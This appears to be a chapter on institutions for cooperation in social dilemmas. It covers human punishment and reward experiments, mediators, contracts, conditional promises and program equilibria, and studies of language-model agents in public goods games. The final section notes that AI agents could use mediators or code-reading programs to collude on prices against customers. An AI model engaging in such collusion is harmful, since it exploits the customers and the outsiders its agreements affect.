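*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants, unlike Fehr and Gächter's students, could choose whether to play with punishment. Gürerk first published it with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach in 2006. In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants in populations of 12 joined either a group with sanctions or one without. Each had 20 tokens to contribute, and contributions to the group's pot were multiplied by 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent took three from another member as punishment or gave one as a reward.

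In the first round, only 37% of participants chose the group with sanctions. They contributed more than the others, 12.7 tokens against 7.3, but earned less because punishment was so heavy. Free-riders earned about 30 tokens in the group with sanctions and 50 in the group without. By the last round, 93% had chosen the group with sanctions, where the average contribution was 19.4 tokens.

The change began with a minority of about 13% of all participants, who joined the group with sanctions at once, contributed at least 15 tokens and punished others. Contributions rose in that group and collapsed in the other. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the group without them, so self-interested players had a reason to move and contribute.

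Punishing was not in a player's own interest, yet 63% of participants punished immediately whenever they moved to the group with sanctions. Gürerk and colleagues interpret this as conformity to what members of that group already did. Conforming also became cheaper as free-riders disappeared, because there was less to punish. Towards the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2% less than those who did not.

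Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five cities, the results met all the criteria set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw, those who did were not earning significantly more than the rest. Between 53% and 69% chose sanctions from the start, so the initial reluctance did not reappear. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against extending the result to places with different cultural traditions.

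### Why rewards did less than punishment

In a further experiment, Gürerk tested punishment and reward separately. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could do both, whereas contributions in a group that could only reward started fairly high and then declined. In the original experiment, people who had been punished raised their contributions in the next round, while rewards had no significant effect.

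One advantage of punishment over rewards is that a threat costs nothing when it works. In the four-player game, the group must give each contributor more than 12 tokens every round to make contributing a best reply through rewards alone. A credible threat to take 13 tokens from each free-rider has the same effect, and nobody has to carry it out if everyone contributes. Rewards have a second-order problem too, because a self-interested player would rather collect them than pay them. Gürerk found that contributors mostly rewarded others who were already contributing, which gave free-riders little reason to change.

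### Punishing people who contribute

People sometimes punish contributors, although the argument so far assumes that punishment falls on free-riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the four-player game for ten rounds in fixed groups. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and the target three. In every city, some students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had themselves. This was rare in Boston and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh.

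| City | Average contribution, no punishment | Average contribution, punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Students contributed less in cities where they punished contributors more. Punishing contributors weakens the deterrent because, under the penalty condition, a player who expects to lose 6 tokens even after contributing everything will be deterred from free-riding only by an expected loss of more than 18.

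Revenge seems to be one motive for punishing contributors. Students who had received more punishment in one round punished contributors more in the next, though they could not tell who had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people want to earn more than the rest of the group, or resent those who make them look selfish. Students punished contributors more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. With only 16 groups of students, these comparisons can't show that weak institutions cause the behaviour, but they are evidence against the idea that people punish one another most effectively where the state does little.

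### Whether groups end up better off

Punishment can raise contributions without making the group richer. When the pot multiplies contributions by 1.6, each extra token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total earnings. A punishment point that costs the punisher 1 token and the punished player 3 lowers those earnings by 4. It must raise contributions by nearly seven tokens, immediately or later, for the group to break even.

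In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, punishment lowered total earnings at first and raised them later. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20% more in the last round. In groups that changed every round, the gain appeared only in the last two rounds.

This pattern suggests that short experiments make punishment look worse than it is. Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, describes an experiment in which Gächter, Renner and Sefton had 207 people play in fixed groups of three for either ten or fifty rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, m was 0.5, and a player could spend one token to deduct three from another.

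| Effect of allowing punishment, per player and round | Ten rounds | Fifty rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Earnings | −4.7 | +3 |

Since each extra token added 0.5 to the group's total, these figures imply that punishment cost each player about 6.5 tokens per round in the short games and 1.8 in the long ones. People who knew they would play fifty rounds contributed more and punished less even in the first ten. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the players had a limited set of punishment strategies, so long games may be worse where people have more ways to retaliate.

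In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once to learn which conditions matter. These features included group size, the number of rounds, the return on contributions and whether players could chat. The experiments involved 7,100 people playing under 360 sets of conditions, half with punishment and half without. The researchers used the first 320 sets to look for patterns and the last 40, each run 8 to 12 times, to test those patterns.

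Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of players' tokens in the first set of games and from 74% to 82% in the second. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale from 0, what a group earns if nobody contributes, to 1, what it earns if everybody contributes everything. Punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first set and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop was borderline and may be due to chance. Earnings may have fallen partly because these players contributed so much without punishment. Fehr and Gächter's students contributed less than 40% without it, so they had far more to gain.

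The effect varied widely around these averages. In the second set, the largest fall was from 0.72 to 0.40 and the largest rise was from 0.63 to 0.81, under different conditions. These are the most extreme of 20 estimates, so they probably overstate the true range, but the effect varied more than chance would produce.

Whether players could chat was the best predictor of how well a group would do with punishment, more than three times as important as any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat, though no game lasted more than 30 rounds. Chat may help groups agree on what they expect and whom to punish, but the experiment did not test how chat works.

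The ratio of what a punishment took from its target to what it cost the punisher hardly helped to predict earnings, although in theory it should decide whether free-riding pays. Perhaps even the weakest punishment was enough when several players used it, or perhaps the statistical model missed the effect. People are also bad at predicting how well groups will do with punishment. When Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to try, none of them did better than the statistical model.

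### Language models that can punish and reward

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment of Gürerk and colleagues for language models. Seven agents, all running the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round they chose a group with or without sanctions, contributed up to 20 tokens to a pot that was multiplied by 1.6, and could then spend up to 20 more on sanctions at the same prices as in the original. They could not talk to one another. The table compares the agents with the human participants.

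| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the last round | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
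| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The models in the last five rows reason at length before answering, and all five contributed less than the four that do not. The o1-mini agents gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of their decisions, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. Within the o3-mini family, however, contributions were higher with more reasoning, although the high setting had only one run.

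Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. At these prices, a reward moves a token from one agent to another without changing the group's total, while a punishment destroys four tokens. This is why the GPT-4o agents, which never punished, earned more than the Llama agents (48.1 tokens per round against 46.8), though they contributed five fewer tokens. Without punishment, the Llama agents' contributions would have earned them about 51 tokens, so their punishments, though rare, seem to have cost each agent more than 4 tokens per round.

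Several differences limit the comparison with people. The human average of 18.3 counts only members of the group with sanctions, and those in the other group gave 2.9. The people played in populations of 12, so when everyone was in one group, a contributor got back 0.13 per token, compared with 0.23 for the agents. The people also had twice as many rounds to learn, and they earned real money. The agents' prompt described the rules but gave no goal, and Huynh and colleagues found that stating a goal can sharply change how much a model contributes.

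Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most of the models only five times, and they ran o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting only once each. When they changed the parameters and the prompt's wording for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, the contrast between those two models largely remained. They ran the games in early 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of the ones they tested.

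## Mediators and contracts: making cooperation conditional and binding

In the last section, players decided whether to punish free-riders after seeing what everyone had contributed. Players can also settle the consequences beforehand. They can let a mediator, a third party that announces its plan in advance, choose actions for everyone who agrees to delegate to it. They can also sign a contract under which anyone who withholds a contribution owes money to the others.

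A three-player game shows how mediators and contracts work. Each player has 1 unit to contribute or keep. Contributions are multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among all three players, so each unit contributed returns m = 0.5 to every player. Each player earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. Whatever the others do, a player earns 0.5 more by keeping the unit than by contributing it.

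### Handing the choice to a mediator

Suppose the mediator announces that it will contribute for all three players if they all delegate their choice to it. If only one or two delegate, it will withhold for them. Anyone can still ignore the mediator and choose for themselves.

A player who expects both of the others to delegate earns 1.5 by delegating too. If it doesn't delegate, the mediator withholds for the other two, so everyone earns 1 if the player withholds, and the player earns only 0.5 if it contributes. If at least one of the others does not delegate, the mediator withholds for the player, as the player would have done anyway. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant.

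Two players can't gain by leaving together, either. The mediator would withhold the third player's contribution, and the two would earn a total of 2 whatever they chose, compared with 3 if they had stayed. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies how mediators can produce outcomes from which no group of players gains by deviating together.

The mediator must be able to act for the players who delegate to it, and they must trust it to follow its plan, but it doesn't need the power to fine or coerce anyone. However, a single refusal ends cooperation. If each player independently delegates 80% of the time, all three do so only 51% of the time. If the mediator also contributed when only two players delegated, free-riding would return, because the third would earn 2 by withholding and 1.5 by delegating.

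A mediator can also learn its plan. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside self-interested learning agents. They trained it to maximise the agents' total payoff, subject to constraints that encouraged the agents to cooperate through it.

### Signing a contract

Suppose the three players instead sign a contract under which anyone who withholds pays 0.6, split equally between the other two. The table gives one player's earnings.

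| Other players who contribute | No contract: contribute | No contract: withhold | Contract: contribute | Contract: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

With the contract, contributing earns 0.1 more in every row, so it is the dominant strategy. Any payment above 0.5 would make it dominant, because a player gains 0.5 by withholding. What a player receives from the others doesn't affect the comparison, because it doesn't depend on the player's own choice. If everyone contributes, nobody has to make the payment.

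If the contract takes effect only when all three players sign, signing is weakly dominant, as joining was in the schemes that bind only if everyone joins. Those schemes could fail because the others might go ahead without a player who refused. Here the other two have no reason to go ahead, since two contributors would only break even.

A contract requires more enforcement than a mediator does, because someone has to observe what each player did and be able to collect the payment, even from a player who regrets signing.

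### Why one-sided promises can fail

Players could also promise to pay each other for contributing, without asking anyone to sign a contract. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) showed that such promises can fail even when they are binding and cost nothing to make, and everyone knows all the payoffs.

In their example, two people, here called Fay and Gus, can each provide one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. Without promises, neither contributes. The table lists Fay's gain first, then Gus's.

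| Who contributes | No promises | Each promises the other 2 for contributing | Fay changes her promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Fay only | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Gus only | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, contributing is weakly dominant and both gain 2. But Fay can do better by changing her promise. In the last column, Gus's promise is the same, while Fay promises to pay him 1.1 for every unit that either of them contributes. She would now owe Gus money for her own contribution, so withholding is better for her whatever he does. Gus then contributes alone, because her payment turns his loss of 1 into a gain of 0.1, and Fay gains 2.9.

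Gus has the same temptation. Either of them could gain almost 3 by being the only one to make promises, but full contribution gives them only 4 in total. Jackson and Wilkie prove that promises between two players can sustain an outcome only if each gets at least as much as they could by being the only one to make promises. Promises could sustain full contribution with different payoffs, such as 3 each if both contribute, 1 each if neither does, and 0 for the contributor and 4 for the free-rider if only one does.

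One-sided promises can also eliminate a good equilibrium. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other, and the best outcome is for the first to swerve, which gives the first driver 1 and the second 2. The first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if this happens. Going straight then becomes the first driver's dominant choice, so the second has to swerve. The first driver gets 2 without ever paying the 20, and the second gets nothing.

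Promises work better with three or more players. In the three-player game, a player can commit to contributing by promising each of the others a large payment if it withholds. In a two-player game, the other player could cancel this commitment by promising to refund the payment, but with three players, a player cancelling it would have to refund two payments after receiving only one. Jackson and Wilkie show that promises can therefore sustain full contribution in symmetric games with at least three players, though nobody contributing is also an equilibrium. Two players can get the same result by adding a third party to hold deposits.

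### Agreed and gradual promises

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), which uses the example of the two drivers, analyses two ways to stop players from manipulating one another like this. One is to let everyone vote on the promises after seeing them. Unless everyone accepts, all the promises lapse and the players play the original game. If Fay made her self-serving promise, Gus could vote against it, and she would gain nothing instead of the 2 she could have had. With a vote, players can reach any division of the largest possible total that leaves everyone better off than some equilibrium of the original game.

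Geffner and colleagues consider this veto unrealistic in many settings, because it lets one player cancel another's binding contract. They mainly propose that players make promises in small steps. Each step limits how much anyone can promise, earlier promises stay in force, and the process continues only if everyone agrees. Players can also promise to throw money away.

Suppose the limit for Fay and Gus is 0.25. In each of nine steps, each promises to throw away another 0.25 if they are the only one to withhold. By the end, a lone free-rider would get 1.75, less than the 2 from contributing, so both contribute. If either promises anything else, the other ends the process and both withhold.

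The limit makes this threat credible. When neither is contributing, a person who starts contributing alone loses 1, and a single promise of 0.25 cannot make up for that. Without a limit, Fay could promise 1.1 at once and get Gus to contribute for her benefit. Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament talks, in which each side gives up weapons gradually so that neither becomes an easy target.

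Small steps can provably achieve almost everything that a vote can. But neither method guarantees a good outcome, because players may still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and some of the bad equilibria remain.

### Programs that read one another

Players can also make their choices depend on one another's without promising payments. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing. In the three-player game, each player could submit a program that contributes if the other two programs are identical to it and withholds otherwise. If all three submit this program, everyone contributes and earns 1.5. If one player submits a different program, the other two programs withhold and that player earns at most 1.

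Tennenholtz proved a version of the folk theorem for games played only once. Programs can therefore also sustain unequal outcomes, such as one in which two players contribute and earn 1 each while the third free-rides and earns 2.

Requiring identical code makes cooperation fragile, because programs that behave alike may still differ by a single character. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program for two players that avoids this problem. With some small probability it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action. The other program may also simulate the first, but the chance of unconditional cooperation eventually ends the chain of simulations.

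Two such programs always cooperate, even if different people wrote them. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3. Against a program that cooperates unconditionally 5% of the time, a program that always defects would get 1.1 on average, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation can support many other outcomes, but not all those in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

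Programs do not require enforced payments, but players must be unable to change their programs after the others have read them, and the programs' choices must be final.

### Contracts between learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tests whether agents that learn by trial and error can find useful contracts. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. The paper also proves that if the proposer has enough contracts to choose from, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes the total payoff.

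This is because the proposer can keep the whole gain, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. It asks the others for a payment on signing that leaves them no better off than if they had refused. In the three-player game, it could charge each of them 0.5. Everyone would then contribute, but the proposer would earn 2.5 and the others 1 each. A limit on payments could make the result fairer but might lower the total. The guarantee also fails if more than one agent can make proposals, because an agent may use its own proposal to improve its bargaining position before another agent's turn.

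In a public goods experiment, groups of two, four or eight agents each invested between 0 and 1 unit, and the pot multiplied investments by 1.2. Under the contract, agents paid the others a set price for each unit they held back. Investing is worthwhile only if this price is above 0.4 in a pair and above 0.85 in a group of eight. Agents that could sign contracts earned far more in total than agents without them, and did far better than agents that could reward one another but could not commit to doing so in advance.

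Contracts were harder to learn in a more complex game, where agents ate apples that grew only if someone cleaned a river. With four or eight agents, standard training gave disappointing results, perhaps because the agents were choosing contracts before they had learned to act under them. When the agents first practised under random contracts, their total reward was at least as high as that of a single controller trained to run all of them.

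Christoffersen and colleagues designed the form of each contract by hand. Their software adjusted the agents' rewards automatically, so no agent could break a contract it had accepted.

### Four mechanisms compared among language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared mediators and contracts with repetition and reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). They instructed each model, in its prompt, to maximise its own points.

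The four games were the three-player public goods game described above, a Prisoner's Dilemma, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that amount. Otherwise the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets that number minus 2. Each player therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

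Under repetition, players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. In the public goods game, grim trigger needs only a 50% chance to sustain cooperation. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partners' recent history. A fuller version also showed them the history of those partners' earlier partners. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players voted for the proposals they approved of. They then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the contract version, whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.

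The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last two columns show the results after Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Four games | Public goods game | Four games, after selection | Public goods game, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
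| None | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.17 | – | – |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated, about half the time in the other games but about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

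Every mechanism except contracts did worse in the public goods game than in the four games overall. Contracts may have been the exception because the models designed them well. In 94% of cases, the proposed contract made contributing at least weakly dominant, so once everyone had signed, contributing was at least as good for each player as not contributing, whatever the others did. With a mediator that requires everyone to delegate, one refusal is enough to stop cooperation, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate.

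In the public goods game with contracts, average payoffs were high but unequal across models. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point each player earns when everyone defects. Since the group average was close to that of full cooperation, payments under the contracts probably account for most of this difference. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, though its results varied widely between runs.

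Reputation did little because the models did not reward cooperation. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In the first round of the public goods game, every model except Gemini free-rode 50% to 100% of the time. Giving the models more history reduced cooperation further.

### Why selection increased cooperation

Without a mechanism, cooperators earn less than defectors, so selection removed the few cooperators. With a contract, a mediator or repetition, selection instead removed models that responded poorly to the incentives. In the public goods game with a mediator, for example, GPT-4o averaged 1.06 points, while Claude and the two Gemini versions averaged about 1.33. As models like GPT-4o became rarer, groups were more likely to agree unanimously to delegate to the mediator, and average earnings rose to 1.5 points.

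A model that does well in a mixed population can also lose its advantage. In one simulation with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest earnings at first and the second-lowest at the end, perhaps because it had fewer partners left to profit from. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk games, which had no contract or mediator, selection sometimes favoured low contributors instead.

The simulation changed only how common each of the six models was. The models could not learn new strategies, such as writing contracts that look fair but favour the proposer, so the simulation doesn't show that cooperation would survive among agents trained to exploit the mechanism.

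The experiment has other limits. The games had two or three players and at most four actions. The software carried out every mediator's plan and every payment perfectly and at no cost. Players could freely transfer points, whereas people cannot transfer everything they value. Each combination of models played only three times, so Tewolde and colleagues rely on averages over many combinations. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Under these mechanisms, everyone defecting and refusing to sign is an equilibrium, as well as cooperation.

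### Agreements that harm outsiders

Mediators and contracts raise the payoffs of the players who use them, but can also help those players harm everyone else. For firms that sell the same product, a high price is much like a public good. They all gain if they all keep the price high, but each gains more by undercutting the others.

Suppose two firms split a monopoly profit of 100 equally. Either could take nearly all of it by charging slightly less, a gain of almost 50. But if each promises to pay the other 50 whenever it undercuts the other's price, neither gains by undercutting. Jackson and Wilkie show that these promises can sustain the monopoly price even if the firms make them separately. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce instead of what to charge, the promises fail as they did for Fay and Gus, and customers benefit.

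Firms can collude through promises to their customers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that if sellers promise to match their competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for all of them. A seller that cuts its price wins no customers from the others, because they automatically lower theirs too.

Tewolde and colleagues also warn that cooperation between AI agents could amount to collusion. Courts can refuse to enforce a price-fixing contract, but this does little to stop firms that let a shared mediator set their prices or use programs that read one another's code. Customers could in theory pay the firms to charge less. But each customer would gain only a little from lower prices, and would gain it even without paying, so the customers would face a free-rider problem of their own.
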